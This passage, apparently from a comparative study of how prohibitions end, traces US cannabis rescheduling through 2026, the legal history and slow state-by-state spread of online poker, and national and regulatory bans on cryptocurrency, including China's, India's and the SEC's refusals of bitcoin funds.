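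The 1992 refusal set out a five-part test for accepted medical use, which included adequate and well-controlled studies showing that the drug works. Schedule I status made such studies difficult to run, and for about fifty years a single farm at the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American researchers could lawfully use. The ban therefore made it harder to produce the evidence that might have ended it. Even winning in court, as NORML did several times, only got a petitioner another review by the agency.

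### Selling openly under a federal ban

After states began legalising medical cannabis in 1996, people who used it under state law were still committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court held in Gonzales v. Raich (2005) that Congress may forbid even cannabis grown at home for a patient's own use. Federal agents raided some dispensaries, but they could not replace the state police.

After the votes in Colorado and Washington, the Justice Department had to decide whether to sue, prosecute or stand aside. In August 2013 James Cole, the deputy attorney general, sent federal prosecutors a memorandum with eight priorities, including keeping cannabis away from minors, keeping profits from gangs, and preventing shipments to states where it was illegal. Cole advised leaving enforcement mainly to the state wherever it regulated the trade well enough to protect those interests. He also wrote that the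 memorandum changed no law and gave nobody a defence in court. The Treasury issued matching guidance to banks in 2014. Colorado's neighbours Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to strike down its system, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memorandum on 4 January 2018, three days after California's first adult-use sales. Every licensed shop could again be prosecuted at the discretion of the local federal prosecutor, but no wave of prosecutions followed. Vermont's governor signed an adult-use law eighteen days later, and fifteen more states have since passed one. By 2018 the trade had customers, employees, tax receipts and supporters in both parties, and a federal crackdown would have required thousands of cases against businesses that state governments had licensed.

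Medical suppliers also had firmer protection. In December 2014 Congress attached a rider, a condition on spending, to the Justice Department's budget, and has renewed it repeatedly. It bars the department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the rider blocks prosecution of people who strictly comply with those laws, but warned that Congress could restore the money at any time and that prosecutors could then charge conduct from earlier years. The rider has never covered adult use. Another rider in the same 2014 budget stopped Washington, D.C., whose voters had just legalised possession, from licensing shops.

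Cannabis businesses that were not prosecuted still faced the other consequences of illegality. Many banks refused them, they could not ship across state lines, and section 280E of the tax code denied them ordinary deductions. For example, a shop that buys cannabis for $600,000, sells it for $1 million, and spends $300,000 on rent and wages makes a profit of $100,000. Under 280E it can subtract only the cost of the goods, so it pays tax on $400,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate it owes $84,000, while another retailer with the same profit would owe $21,000.

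Governments can tolerate cannabis sales for decades without legalising them. The Netherlands has done so for small sales in coffee shops since the 1970s, and the growers who supply most of those shops still break the law.

### The federal government changes sides

President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's schedule in October 2022. In August 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended moving it to Schedule III, which includes drugs such as ketamine and anabolic steroids. HHS had replaced the five-part test with a two-part one that considered first whether doctors already had wide experience of the drug under state rules, and then whether credible science supported at least one use. It found such support for pain, nausea and illness-related loss of appetite.

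Under the new test, medical use in states that had legalised cannabis counted as evidence in the federal decision. *Marijuana rescheduling decision nears as DEA publishes hearing transcript* (MJBizDaily, 2026) reports that at the later hearing a DEA lawyer cited more than 30,000 practitioners and over six million patients in 43 jurisdictions. None of those patients could have counted in 1972. The federal change was delayed partly because medical practice in the states first had to grow large enough for the agency to recognise.

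Rescheduling was slow even after a favourable finding, as the Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* shows. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024 and received over 42,000 comments. The DEA set a hearing for December and chose 25 participants, but two of them accused the agency of opposing the rule it was supposed to defend. In January 2025 the judge suspended the proceedings so that they could appeal, and the process stalled for most of that year. On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to complete the rescheduling quickly.

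On 23 April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved part of the cannabis supply to Schedule III immediately, cancelled the stalled hearing and called a new one on the rest. At the new hearing, held from 29 June to 15 July, the DEA argued for rescheduling after opposing it for half a century, and all seven outside participants argued against it. Supporters could not take part because the agency decided that the proposal did not harm them. NORML argued that the proposal did harm it, because the group wants marijuana removed from the schedules altogether, but Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) reports that the judge refused to revisit the choice of participants.

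According to Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Makes Final Schedule III Case*, the DEA's closing brief, filed in August, defended the two-part test and pointed out that three of its opponents' witnesses had acknowledged some therapeutic benefit. The brief did not mention one of the agency's own pharmacologists, who had testified for the other side that marijuana fails the old five-part test.

Then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported gaps in how the government evaluates drugs. Opponents of rescheduling asked to reopen the hearing. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that the judge, Derek Julius, refused but allowed written arguments on the report until 5 November. He had not announced a recommendation by early December. Once he does, the DEA's administrator, Terrance Cole, will make the final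 decision, and a lawsuit is likely either way.

### What Schedule III makes legal

Selling or possessing a Schedule III drug outside the authorised medical channels is still a federal crime. The April order covers FDA-approved products containing marijuana and marijuana handled under a state medical licence. Everything else stays in Schedule I, including the whole adult-use trade and any plant grown without a medical licence.

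To become federally legal, a state-licensed medical business has to register with the DEA, which must approve it unless registration would be against the public interest or drug treaties. Applicants who filed within sixty days could keep operating while they waited. Federal rules normally require a prescription, but here a state's medical certificate is enough. A treaty obliges the government to buy the entire crop, so the order has the DEA buy each registered grower's harvest for a nominal price and sell it back. The DEA expects state medical licensees to escape 280E, which applies only to drugs in Schedules I and II.

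The first registrations came at the end of October, and by then the DEA had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states. It has also rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). Some businesses are suing over the conditions, and an Ohio trade group has advised companies to withdraw their applications (Angell, 2026, *Cannabis companies should withdraw DEA applications, industry group says*). Registered companies accept federal inspection and paperwork that they avoided under non-enforcement, and some evidently prefer the old position.

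Even if Cole moves all marijuana to Schedule III, adult-use shops will remain illegal under federal law. They would gain the tax deductions, a large part of why the industry wants the change. Full federal legality would take an act of Congress, or at least the removal of marijuana from the schedules. Congress removed low-THC hemp from the Controlled Substances Act in 2018 but has since voted to ban most intoxicating hemp products.

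### The challenge to the April order

Blanche avoided the usual rulemaking by relying on a treaty clause in the 1970 act. When a treaty requires control of a drug, the clause lets the attorney general place it in whichever schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting the obligation, without the normal findings or procedures. The treaty here is the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which the DEA had cited in 2016 as a reason marijuana could not be placed in a less strict schedule than Schedule II. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that Schedule III would satisfy the treaty if the government added some extra rules.

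Three sets of opponents have asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the order, and the court is hearing their cases together. The first is the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana and a drug-testing association, the second is Indiana and Nebraska, and the third includes a pharmaceutical company, an addiction clinic and two doctors. Their best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's 1977 ruling on the NORML petition, which was a victory for the legalisation campaign at the time. The court held that the treaty clause has a limited purpose, and the challengers read it as forbidding any schedule below II unless the treaty requires one. The DEA answers that the 1977 judges relied on legislative history even though the text was plain. It adds that the ruling was meant to protect the health department's role in scheduling, and that the department has now given its view.

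The challengers also argue that Blanche invented a hybrid schedule that Congress never authorised, combining Schedule III status with some Schedule I controls. They object that he treated chemically identical products differently according to who held a licence, and that so large a change needs clear permission from Congress. On 9 September 2026 the court declined to suspend the order while it considers the case, writing that the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay (Angell 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The ruling concerned urgency as much as merit, and New Jersey's record in the betting cases is a reason not to read too much into it.

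### Countries that legalised by statute

Uruguay was the first country to legalise cannabis for adults. President José Mujica's government proposed it in June 2012 and parliament passed the law in December 2013. Residents must register to grow their own, join a club or buy from a pharmacy. Pharmacy sales did not begin until July 2017.

Canada banned cannabis in 1923. In 1972 a government commission recommended that possession no longer be an offence, and courts forced the government to allow medical use from 2001. The Liberal Party promised full legalisation before the 2015 election, won a majority, passed the Cannabis Act in June 2018 and opened the market that October. The ban had lasted 95 years, and the successful attempt to end it took three years.

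Germany's governing coalition agreed in 2021 to license cannabis shops, but adopted a narrower reform after objections based on European Union law. Since April 2024 adults have been allowed to carry up to 25 grams and grow three plants, and since July 2024 non-profit clubs have been able to supply their members. Commercial sale for recreational use is still illegal. Thailand lifted its ban on cannabis in 2022 and later reversed the change, as a later chapter discusses.

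In all three countries, a national government with a parliamentary majority legalised cannabis within one to three years of deciding to act. The United States has not legalised it federally because no president has had a majority in Congress willing to vote for it.

### The same drug on different clocks

| Clock | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban age, federal, from the tax act | October 1937 | April 2026, licensed medical use | 88 years |
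| Ban age, federal, from the present act | October 1970 | April 2026, licensed medical use | 55 years |
| Ban age, Washington State | 1923 | December 2012, adult use | 89 years |
| Challenge time, federal | May 1972 petition | April 2026, licensed medical use | 54 years |
| Challenge time, any state | November 1972, California's failed measure | December 2012, adult use | 40 years |
| Challenge time, Colorado alone | November 2006, first failed measure | December 2012, adult use | 6 years |
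| Challenge time, California medical use | November 1991, San Francisco's vote | November 1996 | 5 years |
| Spread time, medical use | November 1996 | Spring 2016 | 19½ years |
| Spread time, adult use | December 2012 | Not yet reached by the end of 2025 | More than 13 years |

These figures run from five years to nearly ninety, and all of them are defensible. The shortest come from starting the clock in a place that was about to succeed. Colorado took six years, but nobody in 1972 could have known that it would go first, and voters around the country rejected seven other adult-use measures before 2012. A forecaster at the start of a campaign therefore needs the forty-year figure. The six-year figure is useful only once a particular state is close to a majority, and even then the forecaster should include the states that came close and stalled.

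Alaska also complicates the dates. Its supreme court ruled in 1975 that the state constitution protects an adult's private possession of marijuana at home, though selling it remained illegal. Read literally, that was the first opening for adult use, which makes the delay three years rather than forty. Voters made possession a crime again in 1990 and legalised it in 2014.

The federal rows end in April 2026 only because licensed medical use counts as an opening. The federal ban on adult use is still in force, 56 years after the Controlled Substances Act and 54 years after the first petition, so those figures are minimums for the time to adult-use legalisation.

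## Online poker: legal in principle, rare in practice

For most of the time since 2011, the federal government has let any state license online poker, yet only six states have had legal games, compared with 39 that have legal sports betting. Cannabis, by contrast, spread from state to state despite a federal ban. Britain and much of Europe also license online poker, and India banned it along with other online money games in 2025, but the American states again offer the best set of comparable dates.

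### The Wire Act and the payments law

Most states' general gambling laws already made it illegal to run a poker site without a licence. Among federal statutes, the Wire Act of 1961 caused the most trouble. Congress aimed it at bookmakers who worked by telephone. It forbids anyone in the betting business to send bets across state lines by wire, or to send information that helps people bet "on any sporting event or contest". Lawyers disagree about whether those last words limit the whole provision or only the ban on information. Until 2011 the Justice Department took the broader view, under which the act covered poker and every other kind of gambling. The department prosecuted at least seventeen cases of non-sports betting under the act between 2005 and 2011 (Smith 2022, *International Game Technology PLC et al v. Garland et al*).

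The same reading stopped the first state that tried to license online gambling. In June 2001 Nevada passed a law that let its regulators issue licences once they were satisfied that federal law allowed it. The Justice Department told them in August 2002 that federal law did not, and Nevada put the plan aside.

In October 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) as part of a bill on port security. The act restricts payments, though many players took it for a ban on online poker. A gambling business may not knowingly accept credit, transfers or cheques for "unlawful Internet gambling", and payment networks must have procedures for blocking them. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the act, a bet is unlawful only if another federal or state law already prohibits it where the player places it or the site receives it. A bet made entirely within one state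 does not count if that state has expressly authorised it and requires checks on age and location, even if the data pass through another state. The definitions also exempt trades on federally regulated exchanges and many fantasy sports contests, which later helped DraftKings and FanDuel grow.

UIGEA therefore left each state free to legalise online poker within its borders, but the Justice Department still held that the Wire Act prohibited it whenever a signal crossed a state line.

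### The April 2011 indictments

PartyPoker, then one of the largest sites, left the American market as soon as UIGEA passed. PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, all based abroad, stayed. On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors unsealed charges against eleven people, including the founders of all three. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2011) alleged that, because most American banks refused to process poker payments, the companies had disguised them as purchases of jewelry and golf balls from online shops that did not exist. After banks discovered this, the companies' payment processors allegedly turned to small banks in financial trouble, including one in Utah that agreed to handle the money in return for a $10 million investment.

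American players lost access to the main sites almost overnight. The government seized five internet domains, froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries and sought at least $3 billion. Within days PokerStars and Full Tilt signed agreements with the Justice Department that barred deposits by American players but expressly allowed the companies to operate elsewhere.

The charges were violations of UIGEA, operation of illegal gambling businesses, bank fraud and money laundering. None of the nine counts relied on the 1961 Wire Act, so the case did not depend on the department's disputed reading of it.

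### The opinion and its reversal

A question about state lotteries led the department to abandon that reading. In December 2009, New York and Illinois asked whether they could sell tickets online to people inside their own borders. The department's Criminal Division thought the sales were illegal because the data would pass through other states, but it recognized that UIGEA seemed to permit them. It asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which settles the department's legal positions, to decide.

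The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2011) that the act covers only sports betting. The text could be read either way, but the office thought it odd for Congress to ban sending any kind of bet across state lines while banning betting information only when it concerned sports. It also pointed to an early draft of the bill, in which the commas made the sports limit apply to both bets and information. The opinion is dated 20 September 2011, and the Justice Department released it on 23 December (Ifrah Law, *New DOJ Opinion Paves Way to Legal Online Poker*, 2011).

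The office reversed its position in November 2018. In *Reconsidering Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2018), it held that the Wire Act's ban on sending betting information is limited to sports but its other bans are not, and that UIGEA had not narrowed them. Licensed poker sites were again open to prosecution, although the department promised not to bring cases for a period it extended until December 2020.

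New Hampshire's lottery and one of its suppliers sued, and in January 2021 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them that the Wire Act applies only to sports betting, as the Fifth Circuit had held in 2002. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. But the First Circuit cancelled the part of the lower court's order that had set aside the 2018 opinion, so the Justice Department did not have to withdraw it. *First Circuit Says Wire Act Is Limited to Sports Wagering* (2021), a note from the law firm Wiley, says companies could rely on the ruling in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. None of these places had online poker.

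International Game Technology, which supplied 37 state lotteries as well as online casino games, then sued in Rhode Island for the same protection. The department argued that the company faced no real threat of prosecution, but it would not disown the 2018 opinion. Judge William Smith ruled for the company in September 2022, but his order protects only that company, wherever it operates. In Vixio's *IGT Wins Wire Act Case Against Justice Department*, the gaming lawyer Behnam Dayanim called the decision "fundamentally a nothing burger" because it only applied the First Circuit's existing rule. Most poker sites still had no judgment of their own and relied on the department not acting on its opinion.

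### Six states with legal games

The first legal online poker game took place in Nevada on 30 April 2013. Challenge time was nearly twelve years, counted from Nevada's 2001 law. Ban age was six and a half years if counted from UIGEA, or nearly 52 if counted from the Wire Act.

| State | Authorising law | First legal online poker | Joined the interstate compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | June 2001, with rules in December 2011 | April 2013 | February 2014 |
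| Delaware | June 2012 | November 2013 | February 2014 |
| New Jersey | February 2013 | November 2013 | October 2017 |
| Pennsylvania | October 2017 | November 2019 | April 2025 |
| West Virginia | March 2019 | Mid-2025 | November 2023 |
| Michigan | December 2019 | January 2021 | May 2022 |
| Connecticut | May 2021 | None yet | No |
| Rhode Island | June 2023, online casino games | None yet | No |
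| Maine | January 2026, online casino games | None yet | No |

Nevada allows online poker but no other online casino games. Any other state in the table that legalised poker did so in a law that also covered online slots and table games. The Center for Gaming Research's *United States Online Gaming* (2026) lists poker among the games Connecticut permits, but no company has opened a poker room there. It is less clear whether the Rhode Island and Maine laws cover games in which players bet against each other. Maine gave its four tribes exclusive rights, and Track360's *US Online Casino (iCasino) Legal States Tracker 2026* (2026) expects no launch there before 2027.

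West Virginia's start date is the hardest to establish. The Center for Gaming Research does not list the state as having online poker, and it describes Delaware's poker as having ended. But the Michigan Gaming Control Board approved a network linking Michigan, Pennsylvania, Delaware and West Virginia from 10 June 2025 (*MGCB greenlights Rush Street Interactive for multi-state poker with Michigan players*, 2025). Delaware's poker had stopped when the state changed its supplier, and it returned with Rush Street Interactive's network.

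The next table applies the method used earlier for cannabis, starting in the year after the first openings and treating 2026 as complete.

| Measure | Adoptions | State-years at risk | State-years per adoption | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online poker, first legal game, 2014–2026 | 3 | 598 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Online casino games, first legal game, 2014–2026 | 5 | 599 | 120 | 0.8% |
| Laws authorising either, 2014–2026 | 6 | 580 | 97 | 1.0% |
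| Sports betting of any kind, first legal bet, 2019–2026 | 31 | 184 | 6 | 17% |

Three adoptions are too few for a precise rate. An exact 95 percent interval for poker runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 percent a year, and the top of that range is a third of the rate for adult-use cannabis. Including 2013, when Delaware and New Jersey followed Nevada within months, gives five adoptions in 647 state-years, or one in 129. At half a percent a year, legal online poker would take more than a century to reach half the states.

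### Small pools and small revenue

Poker players bet against each other, so a site needs enough people online at the same time who want the same game and stakes. Nevada had under three million residents when its games began, and Delaware had under one million. In February 2014 the two states signed the Multi-State Internet Gaming Agreement, a compact that lets licensed sites seat players from different member states together. Pennsylvania stayed out for more than seven years after legalising online poker. Times Observer's *Pennsylvania Joins Multi-State Poker Pact, Reshaping U.S. Online Gaming* (2025) attributes the delay to "years of legal hesitation", which is consistent with the Justice Department reversing its position on the Wire Act a year after Pennsylvania's law. According to SoloAzar's *Pennsylvania* (2025), the state's entry enlarged the pool of players by more than half and took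 the compact's population past 38 million.

Small player pools do explain why some states authorised poker but had no games. West Virginia, with fewer than two million people, legalised poker in 2019 and had no games until it joined the compact. Connecticut has not joined and has no games. But larger pools have not led many more legislatures to legalise online poker. The compact still had six members in July 2026, according to the Michigan Gaming Control Board's *MGCB authorizes DraftKings to launch multi-state poker in Michigan* (2026). Maine is the only state to have legalised online casino games since Pennsylvania joined.

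Poker also brings in little money, because sites earn only a small cut of each pot. New Jersey's online poker rooms have generally taken in between $20 million and $40 million a year, while the state's other online casino games now bring in more than $2 billion. At the 15 percent tax that New Jersey charged until 2025, $30 million of poker revenue yields $4.5 million. That gives legislatures little reason to pass a law for poker alone, and no state has passed one since Nevada. Low revenue can't explain why laws covering all online casino games have spread almost as slowly, because those games produce a lot of tax.

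### Opposition and the missing court ruling

Track360 argues that online casinos never had an event like Murphy v. NCAA, which freed every legislature on the same day. The Justice Department's 2011 opinion came closest. It removed the main federal objection nationwide, and three states opened within two years. But Nevada had been trying since 2001, and New Jersey's legislature had already passed a bill in January 2011, which the governor vetoed. No other state legalised for more than four years after that, although the opinion still stood. West Virginia and Michigan passed their laws in 2019, after the department had reversed itself, and the First Circuit's ruling in 2021 did not lead to a wave of new laws. Legal uncertainty probably slowed the pooling of players, but it does not seem to have decided which states legalised.

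A Justice Department opinion is weaker than a Supreme Court judgment because the department can withdraw it. This one also could not have set off a rush of states legalizing online poker, since UIGEA had not been stopping them. Poker never won stronger legal backing in the courts. In 2012 a federal judge in Brooklyn held that poker depended too much on skill to count as gambling under the illegal gambling business statute, but an appeals court reversed the ruling a year later.

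Murphy may have helped online poker more than any Wire Act decision did, because some states legalised poker alongside sports betting, which was more popular. The 2017 law that legalised online poker in Pennsylvania also authorised sports betting in case the federal ban fell. Michigan's governor signed the state's sports betting and online casino laws on the same day, and Connecticut put both into one law. Only eleven states still lack sports betting, so few can still legalise the two together.

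Opposition to online casinos is the explanation that best fits the record. Casino owners and their workers' unions fear that online slots will replace visits to the casino, and sports betting raised this worry much less. Sheldon Adelson of the casino company Las Vegas Sands paid for a national campaign against online gambling and supported bills in Congress to restore the broad reading of the Wire Act. The bills failed, but the 2018 opinion largely restored that reading. In California, by far the largest potential market, poker bills failed repeatedly until about 2017 as tribes, card rooms and racetracks fought over who could hold licences and whether PokerStars should be allowed back. Many states that have kept online casinos illegal have legalised sports betting, so a general dislike of gambling can't be the whole reason.

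The dates alone don't show how much of the delay comes from casino lobbying and how much from legislators' own reluctance to put slot machines on every phone. *Ohio governor-elect Acton backs iGaming revenue* (Thompson, 2026) reports that bills in New York, Maryland, Illinois, Indiana and Virginia all failed in 2026, and that two in Ohio were idle in committee in November.

In Washington, D.C., the usual opposition was weaker. The union for the area's hotel and casino workers supported a bill to legalise online casino games, including poker. *Gambling Lobbying in D.C. Smashes Record in Run-Up to Online Casino Vote* (Moore, 2026) reports $1.2 million of lobbying by online gambling companies and their trade group. The bill passed in committee by three votes to one on 18 November. *D.C. committee advances online poker bill* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the one opponent, Christina Henderson,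 objected to paying for the city's budget out of people's addictions but expected the full council to pass the bill. On 1 December the council postponed it indefinitely, then voted 10 to 3 against reconsidering (Tupikova, 2026, *DC Council Postpones Online Casino Bill Indefinitely*).

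## Cryptocurrency: bans by regulators, courts and whole countries

Holding bitcoin has been legal in the United States since it appeared in 2009. The Treasury confirmed in 2013 that ordinary users need no licence, although exchanges must register with it. American regulators restricted which funds could hold cryptocurrency and how banks could store it, and decided which of the thousands of newer tokens counted as unregistered securities. Some other countries banned cryptocurrency altogether.

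These restrictions differ in what they forbid. A national ban makes it illegal to buy or sell cryptocurrency, and sometimes to own it. A bank cut-off leaves the coins legal but stops banks and payment companies from serving people who trade them. A product refusal blocks one way of investing, such as a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

### Twelve countries with absolute bans

The Law Library of Congress surveyed 130 countries for *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2018) and counted eight absolute bans on cryptocurrency and 15 implicit ones, which mostly worked by keeping banks from dealing with it. Its 2021 update counted nine absolute bans and 42 implicit ones. The Law Library compiled both lists before anyone knew which bans would last, so they avoid the selection by outcome that affects the American histories.

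The jump from 23 bans to 51 exaggerates the trend, because the 2021 survey included countries that the 2018 survey had not covered. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reprinted the 2021 table country by country. At least 22 of the table's 42 implicit bans were in these newly covered countries, many of them in West and Central Africa. Tunisia, one of the nine countries with absolute bans, was also newly covered.

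Twelve countries had an absolute ban in at least one of the two surveys.

| Country | 2018 survey | 2021 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Absolute | Absolute | Tightened in July 2025 |
| Bangladesh | Implicit | Absolute | Kept |
| Bolivia | Absolute | Implicit | Lifted in June 2024 |
| China | Implicit | Absolute | Kept, after tightening in 2021 |
| Egypt | Absolute | Absolute | Kept |
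| Iraq | Absolute | Absolute | Kept |
| Morocco | Absolute | Absolute | Kept, with a licensing law in preparation |
| Nepal | Absolute | Absolute | Kept |
| Pakistan | Absolute | Implicit | Lifted in April 2026 |
| Qatar | Implicit | Absolute | Kept |
| Tunisia | Not covered | Absolute | Kept |
| United Arab Emirates | Absolute | Implicit | Lifted by March 2022 |

Three of the twelve have lifted their bans. Bolivia's central bank first prohibited bitcoin in 2014 and renewed the ban in 2020. It lifted the ban on 25 June 2024, after an evaluation by the regional anti-money-laundering body suggested that the country consider opening up, according to the law firm Ferrere (2024). Transactions rose to $294 million in the first half of 2025, from $46.5 million in the same months of 2024, when the ban was in force for all but the last few days, according to Central Banking's *Crypto usage in Bolivia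 skyrockets by more than 500%* (2025).

On 6 April 2018, Pakistan's central bank told banks to stay out of cryptocurrency. Parliament passed a Virtual Assets Act in 2026, and the central bank replaced its 2018 order on 14 April that year. The new order, the State Bank of Pakistan's *Authorizing Opening of Bank Accounts to PVARA's NOC/Licensed VASPs and their Customers* (2026), lets banks open accounts for exchanges licensed by a new regulator, but not buy or hold cryptocurrency themselves. Dawn's *Pakistan legalises virtual assets* (2026) describes this as legalisation, which in this case works through licensing.

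The United Arab Emirates is a doubtful case because the central bank's payment rules of January 2017 prohibited all virtual currencies, but within weeks its governor said the rules did not apply to bitcoin. Dubai set up a dedicated licensing authority in March 2022, which is the latest reasonable date for the opening.

All three countries had already moved from absolute to implicit bans in the 2021 survey, so the bans that ended were already classified as looser. None of the nine absolute bans of 2021 has ended since.

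The eight absolute bans of 2018 were in force for a total of about 60 country-years between June 2018 and December 2026. Three ended, a rate of 5 percent a year, which is close to the rates at which American states lifted their cannabis bans. With so few endings, the exact 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 15 percent. Dropping the Emirates lowers the rate to about 3.6 percent, and adding Vietnam raises it to about 6 percent. The text of the 2018 report describes Vietnam as banning all cryptocurrency activity, though the table of absolute bans omits it, and a Vietnamese law recognising digital assets took effect in January 2026. None of the nine bans of 2021 ended in five years. At a rate of 5 percent a year, the chance of that would have been about one in ten, which is weak evidence that strict bans last longer.

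Algeria, by contrast, tightened its ban. Its 2018 finance law banned buying, selling and holding cryptocurrency. In July 2025 a new law made these criminal offences, along with mining and promotion, punishable by up to a year in prison, according to AlgeriaTech. Algerian banks must now detect and block related payments.

A government can take a long time to lift a ban after deciding to do so, as Morocco's case shows. The foreign exchange authority imposed the ban in 2017. The central bank's governor later announced that a draft law was being adopted (JURIST, *Morocco Central Bank governor confirms cryptocurrency law in progress*), and the text became public in November 2025 (TelQuel, *Crypto-assets*, 2025). In July 2026 the central bank was still reporting progress. By then the banned market had more than six million Moroccan users (Harbil, *BAM Confirms Progress on Crypto Law to Curb Morocco's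 Growing Underground Market*, 2026). Morocco has a population of about 37 million.

### China's three steps

China is the clearest case of a ban that grew stricter. It began mildly in December 2013, when the People's Bank of China and four ministries called bitcoin a virtual commodity and barred banks and payment companies from dealing in it. Individuals could still trade at their own risk. Chinese exchanges found other ways to accept customers' money and became some of the largest in the world.

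In the second step, on 4 September 2017, seven agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling new tokens to the public. They also ordered trading platforms to stop exchanging tokens for ordinary money. The platforms closed within weeks, and several moved abroad. Chinese customers kept using them online or bought coins directly from each other. Mining, the energy-intensive computing that secures bitcoin and earns new coins, continued, and China had most of the world's capacity.

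In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining and trading, and on 24 September ten agencies declared every business activity involving cryptocurrency illegal. The order also covered foreign exchanges serving people in China, and a parallel notice told local governments to phase out mining. Some news reports that spring described the ban on banks handling cryptocurrency as new, but it dated from 2013.

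Each step closed a gap that the previous one had left. The authorities were worried about fraud, about money leaving the country despite its capital controls and, by 2021, about electricity use. China was also developing its own digital currency, so it had less reason than most countries to want private ones.

China's ban has not eliminated cryptocurrency there. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that the country again had about a fifth of global bitcoin mining by January 2022. The payments firm Triple-A estimated that at least 60 million people in China owned cryptocurrency in 2023, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Owning it is not a crime, and Chinese courts have often treated it as property, but no exchange may lawfully serve the public, thirteen years after the first step of the ban. Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, never banned trading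 and has licensed exchanges for ordinary investors since 2023.

In 2014, China's restrictions on cryptocurrency were partial and easy to get around, and the industry was large, with millions of users. Those conditions tended to come before legalisation in the American betting and cannabis cases, but the Chinese government treated them as reasons to tighten enforcement.

### Two bank bans from the same day

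On 6 April 2018, the same day that Pakistan's central bank issued its order, the Reserve Bank of India gave banks and other regulated firms three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currency. Parliament had not made cryptocurrency illegal, and the Reserve Bank did not say it was, but an exchange without a bank account cannot take rupees from its customers or pay them out.

Exchanges and an industry association sued, and in July 2018 the Supreme Court of India refused to suspend the order while it heard the case. Zebpay, one of the largest exchanges, closed its Indian business that September. On 4 March 2020 the court struck the order down, ending a cut-off that had lasted one year and eleven months. The judges accepted that the Reserve Bank had the power to protect the banking system, even against a risk that had not yet materialised. They then considered whether the order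 was proportionate, meaning that it went no further than its purpose required. They ruled that it was not, because it had in effect destroyed a trade that was still lawful, and the Reserve Bank could not point to any bank that had been harmed by serving an exchange.

India's government wanted to ban cryptocurrency. In 2019 a committee led by its finance ministry recommended that Parliament prohibit it, with prison terms of up to ten years, and in 2021 a bill to prohibit most private cryptocurrencies was on the parliamentary timetable. The government never introduced the bill. Instead, in 2022 it began taxing gains at 30 percent, with no allowance for losses, and trading moved to foreign platforms.

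India's and Pakistan's orders of 6 April 2018 were nearly alike, but Pakistan's lasted four times as long. A court ended India's order, and Pakistan's stayed in place until the government wanted a licensed market. Nigeria's central bank told banks to close cryptocurrency accounts in February 2021 and reversed itself in December 2023, without a court defeat or a new statute. Three countries are too few to calculate a base rate, but these cases suggest that a bank cut-off can end quickly, because lifting it takes only a court judgment or a circular.

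### Ten years of refused bitcoin funds

Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, early investors in bitcoin, filed the first application for an American fund that would hold bitcoin on 1 July 2013. Investors could already buy bitcoin directly, but the fund would let them hold it through an ordinary brokerage or pension account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, must approve an exchange's rule before the exchange can list a new kind of product. The SEC refused the Winklevoss fund in March 2017 and again in July 2018, and went on to refuse more than 20 proposals for similar funds.

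The SEC based its refusals on a clause in the Securities Exchange Act that requires an exchange's rules to be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation. It took this to mean that an exchange listing a bitcoin fund needed an agreement to share surveillance data with a regulated market of significant size. Bitcoin itself traded mostly on unregulated platforms. The one regulated market was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where bitcoin futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) had traded since December 2017.

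In October 2021 the SEC let a fund holding CME bitcoin futures begin trading, and in April 2022 it approved another under the same clause it was using to refuse spot funds, which hold actual bitcoin. It reasoned that the CME could detect manipulation of its own futures, but that nobody had shown it could detect manipulation of the coins. Grayscale Investments had applied to convert its large bitcoin trust into a listed spot fund. The SEC refused in June 2022, and Grayscale sued the same day.

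Grayscale argued that the two kinds of fund ran the same risk. The price of bitcoin futures follows the price of bitcoin, so anyone who manipulated the coins would distort both prices, and the CME's surveillance would help equally in either case. Grayscale's evidence showed a 99.9 percent correlation between the two prices. In *Grayscale v. SEC*, decided on 29 August 2023, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously held that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why not, and that the SEC had done neither.

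The judges cancelled the refusal and returned the application to the SEC without ordering approval, much as the same court had sent NORML's marijuana petition back to the government. The SEC had less room than the DEA to refuse again, because it had already approved the futures funds and would have needed a reason that did not also apply to them. The SEC did not appeal. On 10 January 2024 it approved eleven spot funds by three votes to two, and trading began the next day. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, a persistent critic of the industry, voted with the two Republican commissioners, while his two Democratic colleagues dissented.

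US approval of spot bitcoin exchange-traded funds came ten and a half years after the first application, nearly seven years after the first refusal, and a year and a half after Grayscale sued. Canada's first such fund had opened in February 2021.

### The change of government in 2025

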